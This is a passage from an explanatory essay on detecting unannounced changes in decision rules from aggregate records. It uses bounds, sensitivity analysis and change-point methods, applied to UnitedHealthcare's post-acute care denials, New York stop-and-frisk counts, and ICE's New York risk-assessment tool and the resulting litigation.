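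Choosing that amount is a matter of judgement. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less belief, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Weak assumptions can leave the range too wide to be useful. The statistician Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in the 1950s but gave them up as too conservative, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Bounds on a small change in denial rates would often be useless for the same reason, but UnitedHealthcare's changes were large enough that even worst-case bounds are informative.

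### What totals reveal about groups

Totals also limit the possible denial rates within groups, as the sociologists Duncan and Davis pointed out in 1953. Suppose an insurer reports 200 costly requests, 800 routine ones and 140 denials, without saying which requests it denied. The denial rate for costly requests could be anywhere from zero, if all the denials were of routine requests, to 70%, if all were of costly ones. The rate for routine requests must likewise lie between zero and 17.5%.

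Totals for smaller units narrow these ranges. Suppose the insurer has two offices:

| Office | Costly requests | Routine requests | Denials | Possible denials of costly requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | 20 | 110 | 90 to 110 |
| Second | 20 | 780 | 30 | 0 to 20 |
| Both | 200 | 800 | 140 | 90 to 130 |

The first office had only 20 routine requests, so at least 90 of its 110 denials must have been for costly requests. The denial rate for costly requests across both offices therefore lies between 45% and 65%. If the next year's totals imply a rate between 70% and 85%, the insurer must have denied a larger share of costly requests than the year before. An outsider could establish this without seeing any individual decisions.

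In practice the ranges are often wide. If stroke patients made up 10% of UnitedHealthcare's skilled nursing requests in 2022, the company could have denied all of them or none and still had an overall denial rate of 12.6%. An assumption about the direction of a difference can narrow the range. In the example with 200 costly requests, assuming that the insurer denies costly requests at least as often as routine ones raises the lower limit from zero to 14%, the overall rate, even without figures for each office.

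In *Monotone Ecological Inference*, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) used assumptions of this kind to compare Covid-19 vaccination rates among Republicans and Democrats from county totals. They assumed that the difference in vaccination rates between the parties within a county ran in the same direction as the difference between Republican and Democratic counties among people of the same party. This narrowed the range of possible gaps between the parties by about 67% and ruled out a gap of zero. They supported the assumption with about a million individual health records. This suggests that regulators may be able to use a sample of case files to establish which group an insurer treats more harshly, even if the sample is too small or unrepresentative to measure a denial rate.

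Some evidence also suggests that extra assumptions can narrow the ranges without making them wrong. For *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018), Jiang, King and colleagues collected 459 datasets with known true group rates. Their method narrowed the Duncan-Davis ranges by about 45% on average in the real datasets that met its conditions, and the narrower ranges still contained the truth more than 97% of the time.

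### How weak the added skilled nursing requests would have to be

Sensitivity analysis finds the largest departure from an assumption at which a result still holds, as *Difference-in-Discontinuities* (2024) recommends. For UnitedHealthcare, this means finding how weak the new cases would have to be for the 2019 rule to have produced the 2022 denials.

The calculations in the rest of this section use the counts and rates published by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The UnitedHealthcare denials counted here are initial denials, so "approvals" means requests the company did not initially deny.

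For skilled nursing, the figures are:

- 2019: 215,469 requests × 1.4% = about 3,000 denials
- 2022: 272,687 requests × 12.6% = about 34,400 denials
- increase: about 57,200 requests and 31,300 denials

Suppose the 2022 requests consisted of a group matching the 2019 requests in number and kind, plus 57,200 others of an unknown kind. The old rule would again have denied about 3,000 of the first group. To reach the 2022 total of denials, it would have had to deny 31,300 of the others, or 55%.

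An unchanged rule is therefore arithmetically possible, but only if the added requests were very unusual. The company would have had to deny them at about 39 times its 2019 rate for skilled nursing requests, and at a higher rate than it denied inpatient rehabilitation requests that year (44%).

Assuming a limit on how much the added requests differ gives a less extreme estimate. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes assumptions that cap the gap between the average outcomes of observed and unobserved cases. If the old rule's denial rate for the added requests were at most 20 percentage points above the 2019 rate, it would have denied at most 21.4% of them. Total denials would then be no more than about 15,300, or 5.6% of all 2022 requests, and at least 7.0 points of the actual 12.6% denial rate would be due to a stricter rule. Readers who find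 20 points too high or too low can use another number.

The assumption that the 2019 kind of request persisted in full may be wrong, since most of the patients in 2022 were presumably different people. If half of the 2022 requests were of a new kind, the old rule would need to deny only 24% of that half. If all of them were, the old rule would need to be nine times as likely to deny a request as it was in 2019. The larger the share of new requests, the less often the old rule would need to deny them, but a larger share also requires a broader change in the patients, which should be easier to find in other medical records.

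The comparison of 2019 with 2022 is also fairly favorable to the company. Between 2021 and 2022 alone, skilled nursing requests rose by about 19,800 and denials by 15,900, so the old rule would have had to deny about 80% of the added requests to account for the increase.

### Falling approvals amid rising requests

The inpatient rehabilitation figures are much harder for the company to explain. Requests rose from 34,476 in 2019 to 46,395 in 2022, but approvals fell from about 19,400 to 13,300. If the rule had stayed the same, additional weak requests would have increased denials without reducing approvals. Either the rule changed, or the company received more than 6,000 fewer requests that the old rule would have approved.

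This gives a general test. Let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of requests in the earlier and later periods, and A₀ and A₁ the numbers of approvals:

if n₁ > n₀ and A₁ < A₀, added requests alone cannot explain the change

An equivalent condition is that denials rise by more than requests. The test needs only two totals for each period. No one has to estimate how weak the added requests were, because the test works even if they were as weak as possible.

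The table gives the worst-case bounds for all three facility types. Each range assumes that requests like those of 2019 were all still present and that the old rule could have denied any share of the added requests, from none to all.

| UnitedHealthcare, 2019 to 2022 | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in requests | +57,200 | +11,900 | +600 |
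| Change in denials | +31,300 | +18,100 | +2,800 |
| Change in approvals | +25,900 | −6,200 | −2,200 |
| 2022 denial rate possible under the 2019 rule | 1.1% to 22.1% | 32.4% to 58.1% | 49.9% to 57.0% |
| Actual 2022 denial rate | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% |

Random variation is small enough to ignore. If each 2019 rehabilitation request had an independent 43.6% risk of denial, the number of approvals would typically vary by only about 90.

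The most striking change came between 2021 and 2022, when rehabilitation requests rose by 1.6%, from 45,682 to 46,395, while approvals fell by 35%, from about 20,400 to 13,300. If the rule had stayed the same, there would have to have been about 7,100 fewer approvable requests and 7,800 more deniable ones within a year. A stricter rule is a far simpler explanation, though such a shift in the requests is logically possible.

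The same test flags one of CVS's facility types, long-term acute care. Requests rose by 24% between 2019 and 2022, while approvals fell from about 2,040 to 1,820. Receiving about 220 fewer approvable requests would be enough to explain the drop in approvals, so this is much weaker evidence than UnitedHealthcare's figures.

A rise in denials when requests fall suggests a change of rule, because withdrawing requests cannot create denials under an unchanged rule. Between 2021 and 2022, Humana's long-term acute care requests fell by about 270 and its denials rose by about 920. Without a change of rule, Humana would have had to receive at least 920 new requests that the old rule would deny.

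Passing the test is weak evidence that an insurer has not tightened its rule. An insurer that is gaining members can tighten its rule considerably and still approve more requests each year, as UnitedHealthcare's skilled nursing figures illustrate.

### How the unrecorded case mix can change

Outcomes can change because different people enrol or need care. The subcommittee found "no indication" that Medicare Advantage members had changed in ways that would reduce their need for post-acute care. It cited analyses by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. For each year from 2019 to 2021, MedPAC found that patients' age, other illnesses and ability to function were too similar in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare to explain why the private plans paid skilled nursing facilities less. The subcommittee also cited 2021 data from the insurers' lobby group,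 America's Health Insurance Plans, showing that Medicare Advantage had a slightly larger share of members over 75 than traditional Medicare and a slightly smaller share who described their health as very good or excellent.

This evidence makes it unlikely that Medicare Advantage had attracted unusually healthy people, but it does not establish that the requests UnitedHealthcare received stayed the same. It compares two programmes in the same year, so it would not reveal a change that affected patients in both. It covers all Medicare Advantage insurers, not UnitedHealthcare alone, and MedPAC's analysis covered skilled nursing but not rehabilitation. It also ends in 2021, before the largest one-year increases in UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for skilled nursing and rehabilitation. Most importantly, doctors can begin to request facility care for milder cases even if members' average health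 stays the same.

MedPAC staff had also suggested that some people may choose traditional Medicare to avoid prior authorization. The subcommittee replied that most people need post-acute care after an unplanned event such as a fall or stroke, when they have already chosen a plan. This is a good argument that patients don't choose a plan based on their future need for rehabilitation, but it doesn't address which patients later request rehabilitation.

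Documentation can change even when patients' conditions stay the same. A hospital may start describing a condition more fully, or leave out a detail that the insurer needs. This counts as a change in the decision rule if the insurer caused it, for example by redesigning its form and then denying requests that no longer contain the right details. If hospitals adopt new coding habits on their own, the change is in the cases reaching the insurer. In April 2022 UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth told staff who took requests by phone not to guide providers or give them answers to naviHealth's questions. The published totals are not enough to determine whether this affected denials.

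The pandemic waivers may also have brought in weaker requests, because they let facilities accept patients they would previously have turned away. Besides the three-day hospital rule for skilled nursing, the government waived a rule on the mix of patients that inpatient rehabilitation facilities must treat, and a lower payment rate for some patients in long-term acute care hospitals. But the waivers were in force from March 2020 to May 2023, so they cannot easily explain why rehabilitation approvals fell by 35% between 2021 and 2022, unless hospitals suddenly began to use them differently.

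An insurer can also add new cases to the data by requiring approval for more care. CVS received about 26,000 more post-acute requests in 2022 than its enrolment growth of roughly 40% would predict. If CVS had denied the other requests at its 2019 rate of 24%, it would have needed to deny about 41% of these extra ones to reach its 2022 total of denials. That rate is quite believable, so the small rise in CVS's pooled denial rate is poor evidence of a stricter rule. UnitedHealthcare's new reviews of home health care cannot directly explain its facility figures, because the table counts only facility requests.

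Approvable rehabilitation requests could also have disappeared because patients and families had come to prefer home care, partly because of the pandemic, as UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee. But in traditional Medicare, the rate of home health use was 1.3% lower in 2022 than in 2021, so there was no general move towards home care that year. The preference would also have to be concentrated among patients with strong cases for rehabilitation, while thousands of patients with weak cases took their place. Independent re-review of the case files could settle whether that happened.

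### When applicants respond to the rule

An insurer's reviews can change who applies, as EviCore's "sentinel effect" illustrated. In a 2023 American Medical Association survey cited by the subcommittee, 78% of physicians said that prior authorization sometimes led patients to abandon treatment. When this happens, a stricter rule causes part of the change in case mix, so the rule and the case mix are no longer separate explanations.

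Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and denies 100. It then adopts a rule that would deny 300 of them, but doctors learn to anticipate the rule and don't submit 150 of the 200 requests that have become deniable. The insurer now receives 850 requests and denies 150, so its denial rate is 18%. It would have been 30% if doctors had submitted requests as before. Adjusting for recorded features would not correct this if the withheld requests had the same values for those features as the others.

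Refusals can also lead to new requests. A hospital may resubmit a denied request with more evidence, or ask for a place in a skilled nursing facility after the insurer refuses rehabilitation. If the insurer counts each attempt separately, a stricter rule raises the number of requests, and an analyst could mistake the increase for growing demand.

A related form of feedback occurs in medical software, when a prediction changes the outcome it was meant to predict. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) considers models that predict how patients will fare under standard care. These models can be tested only on the outcomes of patients who stay under standard care, and those patients are mostly low-risk because doctors give extra treatment to patients with high predicted risk. Monitoring that ignores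 this can raise false alarms or take a long time to detect a real problem.

They prove that standard monitoring of these remaining patients is still valid under either of two conditions, provided that it compares patients with the same predicted risk instead of using an overall average:

- Among patients with the same predicted risk, the doctor's choice of treatment is unrelated to how the patient would have fared under standard care. The comparison can also hold other recorded features fixed.
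- The choice is related to the patient's prospects, but the resulting bias stays constant over time, so it cancels out when the monitor compares periods.

For insurance requests, the decision whether to apply corresponds to the doctor's treatment choice. The first condition fails if doctors hold back the weakest requests within a stratum. The second is reasonable while the rule stays the same, because doctors' habits may then be stable too. It is likely to fail after a policy shift, which gives doctors a reason to change which requests they send. Comparing similar cases is still worthwhile, but the mathematical guarantee may not hold after a policy shift, which is when a regulator needs it.

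An alarm also does not identify its cause. When Feng and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, the method raised an alarm in late 2020. They listed three possible reasons: the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery during the pandemic, and Covid-19 had affected many patients' health.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) lists further kinds of feedback for a model that predicts hospital readmissions. For example, staff may use the model only for difficult cases, and patients may join or leave a hospital system because of how well the model works. In the paper's simulations, a monitor that ignored the effect of predictions on treatment was "highly erratic". It was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone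 but among the slowest in some other scenarios. Assigning treatments at random removed the bias by design but sped up detection only when the change affected the treatment that doctors otherwise chose less often.

For denials, counting approvals partly avoids the problem. In the example with 1,000 requests, the stricter rule reduces approvals from 900 to 700 no matter how many hopeless requests doctors hold back. Approvals fall further if patients with good cases give up too, which a regulator would also want to know.

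Approvals should be compared with enrolment, since a growing insurer will normally approve more requests. Requests to CVS for inpatient rehabilitation grew by 44% between 2019 and 2022, slightly faster than its enrolment, but approvals grew by only 23%. The rise in total approvals therefore hid a fall of about 12% in approvals per member. Requests per member did not fall, which suggests that the cause was not a decline in members' need for rehabilitation.

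## Dating a change in past records

The comparison of UnitedHealthcare's denials in 2019 and 2022 relied on an analyst choosing those two years. With a longer series, an analyst can instead use the data to estimate when a change occurred. Retrospective methods search a complete past record for one or more change points, which are moments when the process that produces the series changes. The analyst can then check the estimated date against other dates, such as a software release or a new instruction to staff. Live monitoring, in which someone must decide whether to raise an alarm as cases arrive, needs different methods.

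The choice of series usually matters more than the choice of method. For denials, a standardised rate or the rate within one stratum is better than the overall rate.

### Segments, costs and penalties

Records from ICE's New York City field office provide a small example. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, studied how the office used ICE's risk tool between 2013 and mid-2019. Among people whom the law allowed ICE to release, the office detained without bond 59.8% in 2013, 59.6% in 2014, 91.6% in 2015, 94.5% in 2016, 97.4% in 2017, 98.4% in 2018 and 97.7% in the first part of 2019.

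A change-point method cuts such a series into segments and treats the rate as constant within each one. The cost of a segment measures how badly a constant rate fits it. A common choice is the sum of squared differences between the yearly values yₜ and their mean ȳ in the segment:

cost of a segment = Σ (yₜ − ȳ)²

Extra segments never make the fit worse, and seven segments of one year each would fit perfectly. The method therefore adds a penalty β for each change point and chooses the division with the lowest total:

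total = sum of the segment costs + β × number of change points

The table gives the best division of the New York series for each number of change points, with two different penalties.

| Change points | Cost | Total if β = 50 | Total if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,906 | 1,906 | 1,906 |
| After 2014 | 32 | 82 | 42 |
| After 2014 and 2016 | 5 | 105 | 25 |
| After 2014, 2015 and 2016 | 1 | 151 | 31 |

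With either penalty, the method finds a change between 2014 and 2015. ICE removed the tool's bond recommendation in February 2015. Only the lower penalty also gives a change between 2016 and 2017, and ICE removed the release recommendation in 2017. Whether the method detects the later change thus depends on the penalty the analyst picks. A common default is β = 2σ² log n, where σ is the typical size of the random variation and n is the number of observations. It is safer to try a range of penalties and report which change points remain at the high ones.

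For denials or detentions, measuring misfit with the binomial distribution is often better than using squared differences, because it gives more weight to periods with more cases. For a segment with n cases, x denials and a denial rate p = x/n, the misfit is −2[x log p + (n − x) log(1 − p)]. But this formula assumes that cases are independent and equally likely to be denied within a segment, so when there are thousands of cases, even small differences look significant. Under that assumption, the rise of 2.8 points between 2015 and 2016 is about 3.2 standard errors, and a binomial method could easily report a change there.

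The 2015 rate probably fell between the 2014 and 2016 rates because January 2015 came before the new version of the tool. If a twelfth of the year's cases fell in January, and the office detained 60% of those people without bond, as it did in 2014, then the rate for the other eleven months was 94.5%, the same as in 2016. When a change happens partway through a period, the rate for that period falls between the old and new rates, which can look like a separate step. Monthly data would remove most of this problem.

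### Searching for the best division

A series of seven yearly values can be divided into consecutive periods in 64 ways, and a computer can try them all. Eighty monthly values can be divided in about 6 × 10²³ ways, so longer series need a search method that doesn't try each one.

Binary segmentation is the simplest:

1. Find the single cut that lowers the cost most.
2. Keep it if it lowers the cost by more than the penalty; otherwise stop.
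3. Repeat the search separately in each of the two parts.

Binary segmentation is fast but can miss a temporary change. Suppose an insurer denies 10% of requests for ten months, 20% for the next ten, and 10% for the last ten. With no cuts, the sum of squared deviations from the mean, measured in percentage points, is 667. The best single cut lowers it only to 500, because one side still mixes high and low months. If each cut adds a penalty of 200, the total with one cut is 700, which is more than 667, so binary segmentation stops and reports no change. Two cuts would lower the sum to zero, for a total of 400 with penalties.

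An exact search avoids this by building up the answer from shorter series. Let F(t) be the lowest possible total for the first t observations. The last change point before t must fall at some earlier time s, so:

F(t) = minimum over s < t of [F(s) + cost of the segment from s + 1 to t + β]

with F(0) = −β so that the first segment carries no penalty. The computer works out F(1), F(2) and so on, remembering the best s each time, and then traces the change points back from the end. The number of steps grows with the square of the length of the series.

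PELT, short for "pruned exact linear time", gives the same answer as the plain exact search with less computation. If F(s) plus the cost of the segment from s + 1 to t is already at least F(t), then a last change at s can never give a lower total cost than one at t, whatever data come later, so the algorithm drops s from all future comparisons. When changes occur regularly throughout a long series, computing time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the series. A few years of monthly denial rates are short enough for the plain exact search, so there is little reason to use binary segmentation on them.

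### Bayesian versions

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, which states how probable different numbers and dates of change points are before anyone looks at the data. It then updates them:

P(change points | data) ∝ P(data | change points) × P(change points)

In Bayesian methods, the prior serves the same purpose as the penalty, since a prior that favours few changes raises the evidence needed for each one. These methods can also give a probability for every date, which is more informative than a single date. For example, an analyst might find a 60% chance that the rule changed in March, 25% for April and 15% for all other months combined. Some Bayesian methods return only the most probable set of change points, which loses most of this advantage.

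### Season, trend and autocorrelation

The methods so far assume that a series is flat between changes, apart from independent random variation. Real outcome series are rarely like that.

If denials rise every winter, a method that assumes a flat series will report a change each autumn and another each spring. The analyst can estimate an average effect for each calendar month and subtract it, or include those effects in the function the method minimizes. Either approach needs several years of data, and the seasonal estimate can absorb policy shifts that fall in the same month two years running.

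A gradual trend causes a similar error. A method that fits constant segments approximates a slope with a series of steps, and each step becomes a false change point. Fitting a straight line within each segment avoids this, because only a jump or a change of slope then counts as a change point.

Autocorrelation means that neighbouring values resemble each other more than chance would predict. A flu outbreak may affect an insurer's requests for two or three months. Runs of high values then occur without any lasting change, so the standard penalty is too low. If each month's random deviation carries over a fraction ρ of the previous month's, the variance that matters for comparing long segments is larger by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, and the penalty should be about three times as high. A real policy shift also makes neighbouring months look alike, so it is safer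 to estimate ρ from what remains after fitting the segments than from the raw series.

### How precisely the data can date a change

An estimated date is more precise when the jump Δ is large relative to the random variation σ. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval is 11σ²/Δ² periods on either side of the estimate. Suppose an insurer's denial rate rises from 10% to 12%. With 1,000 requests a month, σ is about 0.95 percentage points and the interval is roughly two and a half months either way. With 250 requests a month, it is about ten months either way. Autocorrelation of ρ = 0.5 would make both intervals three times as wide.

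Adding more years of data before and after the change does little to narrow the interval for its date, since only the periods near the change help to locate it. Splitting months into weeks doesn't help much either, because weekly rates are noisier. An analyst may therefore be certain that a small shift happened at a small insurer and still be unable to match it to a particular memo or software release.

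### Segmented regression with a known date

When there is a candidate date T from some other source, such as a version log, the analyst can fit a segmented regression:

rateₜ = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + d·Dₜ·(t − T) + seasonal effects + error

Here Dₜ is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. The coefficient c measures the immediate jump, and d measures the change in slope. Without the slope terms, a trend can be mistaken for a policy effect. If a denial rate rises by 0.1 points every month for four years, the average for the last two years is 2.4 points higher than for the first two, even without any jump or change in slope at the midpoint. Segmented regression would estimate c and d as zero.

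The usual test for a change at a given date is valid only if the date comes from outside the series. An analyst who picks the steepest point on a graph and then tests for a change there will find "significant" changes in pure noise. The usual threshold for a test of a single coefficient at the 5% level is 3.84, but it should be almost 9 if the analyst has searched the middle 70% of the series for the best date.

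The official date of a policy change, T, may not be when decisions changed. Staff may start following a new policy before it is official, or take months to adopt it. Analysts therefore often leave out data from the few months around T, or check whether a search without a fixed date finds the same date.

### New York police stops, 2006 to 2013

Ferreira and colleagues proposed using change-point detection to find unannounced policy changes. They argued that it can work where other audits cannot, since nobody can send artificial pedestrians past a police officer to see whom the officer stops. Auditors could also use it to focus more expensive audits on the weeks around a suspected change.

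The program Tetra uses a Bayesian method to find change points in a series. It first removes outliers and smooths the series. It then takes an initial estimate of the number of changes, which the user supplies or the program derives from a running total of deviations from the mean. The prior gives more weight to numbers near that estimate and equal weight to all dates. Tetra then finds the most probable set of change points, with a minimum segment length set by the user.

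They applied it to the number of stops per day under New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2006 to 2013, with a minimum segment length of 15. It found 31 change points, which they sorted by hand:

| Category | Change points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal | 16 | Drops in summer and around the end of the year |
| Unusual inputs | 6 | Hurricane Sandy, October 2012 |
| Announced policy change | 1 | More training and staffing in "high impact" zones, March 2012 |
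| Unannounced policy change | 8 | Three successive drops in 2013 |

The hurricane shows that the method can detect a real disruption. On 29 October 2012 police made 193 stops, compared with an average of 1,147 a day in the previous week. The program marked the start of the drop on that day and its end on 10 November, though a gap of only 12 days seems inconsistent with the minimum length of 15 days. The reasoning behind the eight "unannounced policy changes" is much weaker.

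Ferreira and colleagues attributed a change point to policy when season or unusual inputs could not explain it. They had no record of how many people were on the streets, how many officers were on patrol or how many crimes people reported, so they could have mistaken a change in any of these for a change in policy. The number of stops per day is roughly the number of people officers observe multiplied by the share they stop, and only the share reflects the decision rule. An outsider who has an insurer's monthly number of denials but not its number of requests faces the same problem.

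The change announced in March 2012 moved officers to different areas. This changes which pedestrians they see, so stops could fall without any officer judging a given pedestrian differently. The match with the announcement confirms that the detection program can find a date on which something changed in how the police operated, but it is only one match. The paper says the policing programme went through multiple announced changes but does not say which of them fell in these eight years and went undetected.

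It is also too easy to match change points to news events afterwards. Thirty-one change points in eight years is about one every three months, and New York usually has some news event close to any given date. The paper links a rise in stops on 22 September 2011 to the Occupy Wall Street protests, which had begun five days earlier. That link may well be right, but the procedure had no preset rule for how close an event had to be or whether it should raise or lower the number of stops.

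The 16 seasonal change points came from a model with no seasonal terms. Smoothing may have added others by creating autocorrelation between neighbouring days. A model that accounted for seasonality and autocorrelation would probably have found fewer change points, leaving fewer to attribute to policy.

The evidence for 2013 is considerably better. Three successive drops brought stops down to about 10% of their level at the start of the year. That same year, a court ruled the police's practice unconstitutional and a leading mayoral candidate campaigned against it. The number of pedestrians could hardly have fallen that far. Ferreira and colleagues also ran the program on the percentage of stops that led to an arrest, and found three change points close to the three drops in stops. The records include every stop, so this percentage has a proper denominator. Fewer people on the streets would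 reduce the number of stops but would not obviously change the share that ended in arrest. The other five unannounced changes had no such support.

### ICE's risk tool and its version dates

The records from ICE's New York office are a better test of dating methods because the dates of ICE's software changes are known. The records also include the tool's recommendation and the supervisor's final decision for each person. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained them through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Koulish and Evans analysed 33,413 cases from the office. About 35% of these people were subject to mandatory detention, leaving roughly 20,400 whom ICE could have released.

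The tool rates each person as a low, medium or high risk to public safety and, separately, as a low, medium or high risk of flight. It turns the two ratings into a recommendation. An officer and then a supervisor agree or disagree, and the supervisor decides. ICE made three major revisions in the period:

- **December 2013:** ICE changed the scoring to reduce disagreements between the tool and supervisors.
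- **February 2015:** The tool stopped recommending bond. It recommended release only for people with a low rating on both scales, and ICE changed how people got those ratings.
- **June 2017:** The tool stopped recommending release.

The yearly counts for people eligible for release show the effects. The table omits only the recommendations that referred the case to a supervisor.

| Year | Tool: detain without bond | Tool: bond | Tool: release | Final: detained without bond | Final: bond | Final: released |
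|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 49.9% | 1,341 | 61 | 59.8% | 1,112 | 960 |
| 2014 | 53.1% | 580 | 292 | 59.6% | 559 | 1,025 |
| 2015 | 74.7% | 26 | 80 | 91.6% | 45 | 116 |
| 2016 | 72.2% | 0 | 83 | 94.5% | 1 | 84 |
| 2017 | 79.7% | 0 | 148 | 97.4% | 4 | 73 |
| 2018 | 86.6% | 0 | 0 | 98.4% | 1 | 51 |
| 2019 (part) | 88.9% | 0 | 5 | 97.7% | 1 | 37 |

The columns for bond and release recommendations drop to zero or close to it, so anyone who has them can find the software changes without a statistical method. (The source does not explain the five release recommendations in 2019.) Outsiders who have only the final outcomes need change-point methods.

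Final outcomes changed more than the tool's recommendations. Between 2014 and 2015, the share of people the tool recommended detaining without bond rose by about 22 points, while the share supervisors detained without bond rose by 32. Supervisors also became stricter when the tool left the decision to them. In 2014, the tool recommended bond or release for 872 people, but 1,584 received one or the other, so supervisors must have granted it to at least 712 people on their own judgement. In 2018, the tool referred 440 cases to supervisors, but only 52 people in the whole office received bond or release, so at least 88% of the referred cases ended in detention without bond.

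Releases fell with both later revisions, from 26% of decisions in 2014 to 6% in 2015, and from 5.5% in 2016 to 2.4% in 2017. For eligible people as a whole, most of the decline came with the February 2015 revision, under President Obama, two years before the one that attracted public attention.

ICE's release rate for people with low ratings on both scales fell sharply twice. Koulish and Evans report that it was between 50% and 70% under the versions in use before February 2015, between 30% and 40% in 2015, and less than 5% under the Trump administration's versions.

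### Overrides before the software changed

Among people with a low public-safety rating, the share of the tool's recommendations that staff overrode rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then dropped quickly when the new version arrived in June. ICE supervisors had begun to detain people whom the tool still recommended for release, so outcomes changed some months before the code did.

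The yearly counts support this. In 2016, the tool recommended release for 83 people, and the office released 84. In 2017, the tool recommended release for 148 people, presumably all before the June revision. Even if everyone who got release or bond that year was among those 148, the other 71 were detained without bond.

The Intercept reported in 2020 that ICE's New York office had diverged from the tool less than 1% of the time since 2017. This figure can only be true of the months after June 2017, when the tool no longer made the recommendation that supervisors had been rejecting. A low override rate after a revision may mean only that ICE has fitted the tool to what its staff already do.

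Koulish and Evans conclude that officers "trained" the algorithm, because ICE judged the tool by how often staff overrode it and changed it to reduce disagreement. The timing fits, but a February 2017 instruction could have caused both the overrides and the revision. In it, the Secretary of Homeland Security, John Kelly, told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, regardless of criminal history. On either account, a segmented regression that sets the change at June 2017 would count the strict spring months as part of the old policy and so underestimate the change. February 2017 would be a better candidate date for the change in the decision rule, although no new version of the tool came out that month.

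### A low-risk group with changing membership

The risk ratings are unreliable strata because ICE's own tool assigns them, and its February 2015 revision changed who could get a low rating. Before the revision, the tool based flight risk on factors such as family ties, a stable address and length of residence. Afterwards, it relied mainly on the date of entry, and recent arrivals could no longer get a low flight-risk rating. Some offences that had counted as minor, such as drug possession, now led to a medium public-safety rating.

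Koulish and Evans publish counts and rates for each combination of ratings, which makes it possible to calculate how the share of people in each group changed. About 39% of eligible people had a low flight rating in 2014, 84% in 2015 and 38% in 2017. The share with a low public-safety rating fell from 23% in 2014 to 10% in 2015, then rose to 29% in 2017. ICE's arrest priorities changed at about the same times, in November 2014 and early 2017, so these shifts reflect both new scoring and a different mix of people.

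The drop in releases from 50–70% to 30–40% is thus measured between two different groups with the same label. The direction of the error is unclear. The new scoring excluded recent arrivals and people with drug offences, which should have left a group that officers would release more readily. But it also gave low flight ratings to long-settled people without family ties or a stable address, who would have scored worse before. An analyst with the underlying records could solve this by scoring every case under one version of the rules.

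Without those records, analysts can pool all eligible people regardless of rating, since new ratings cannot change who is in the pool. A change in who is arrested can, but there is a limit to how much it could explain. In 2014 the office detained without bond 84% of people rated high on both scales, the group it detained most often. If everyone it arrested in 2015 had been in that group, the 2014 rule would still have detained only about 84% of them without bond, compared with the actual 92%. The mix of ratings therefore cannot explain the whole rise, unless the people arrested in 2015 were worse risks in ways the old scoring missed.

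### Reconciling the published figures

The best-known statistic about the New York office comes from the NYCLU. In *The NYC ICE Office Has Pretty Much Stopped Releasing People*, McCormack and Belsher (2020) wrote that the share of low-risk people "granted release" had fallen from about 47% to 3%. The Intercept reported the change as a rise in detention from 53% to 97% and attributed it to the algorithm's recommendations. The underlying counts are of final decisions, not recommendations. They appear in a court declaration by the political scientist David Hausman, which Hellerstein (2020) quotes at length in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*.

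| Group and outcome | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Low on both scales: released | 348 of 874 (39.8%) | 9 of 322 (2.8%) |
| Low on both scales: released or given bond | 409 of 874 (46.8%) | 12 of 322 (3.7%) |
| Low on both scales: detained without bond | 465 of 874 (53.2%) | 310 of 322 (96.3%) |
| All eligible: released | 2,227 of 13,532 (16.5%) | 109 of 6,788 (1.6%) |
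| All eligible: given bond | 1,719 of 13,532 (12.7%) | 4 of 6,901 (0.1%) |

The 47% includes people who got bond, while the 3% matches release alone. A consistent comparison is either 46.8% to 3.7% with bond included or 39.8% to 2.8% for release alone. The inconsistency barely affects the size of the drop, but it would matter for a smaller change.

The choice of periods matters more. The 47% is an average over more than four years, during which ICE removed the bond option and redefined the low-risk group. It is lower than the rate before 2015 and higher than the rate in 2015 and 2016. For all eligible people, the split at June 2017 is misleading, because about nine in ten of the releases in the "before" period were in 2013 and 2014. Someone who saw only the fall from 16.5% to 1.6% would naturally attribute it to the June 2017 revision, even though most of the fall had happened two years earlier.

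### The lawsuit and the 2022 settlement

The NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued in February 2020 over what they called the "No-Release Policy", which they said began in mid-2017. The initial decision was important because of the delay before a hearing. According to McCormack and Belsher, the median wait to see an immigration judge had grown from 11 days in 2014 to nearly three months in late 2018.

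ICE denied that any such policy existed and offered an explanation based on case mix. William Joyce, a deputy director of the office, stated that 2,108 of its 2,477 arrests (85%) in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charges. His statement, as Hellerstein quotes it, gives no figure for an earlier year, so it is not evidence of a change in case mix. The tool's ratings suggest that the mix had shifted toward lower-risk people, since the share rated a low risk to public safety rose from about 16% in 2016 to 29% in 2017. A large number of people with criminal records also cannot explain why ICE stopped releasing those with low ratings on both scales.

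Joyce also cited a national rise in the number of released people who failed to appear at their hearings. If officers responded by detaining people they would once have released, the rise would be a reason for changing the decision rule, not evidence that the rule had stayed the same.

Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction at the end of March 2020, ordering the office to return to individual assessments. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, he found Hausman's figures persuasive and found a "clear and substantial likelihood" that the plaintiffs could prove the policy existed. The plaintiffs went back to court that December to have the injunction enforced.

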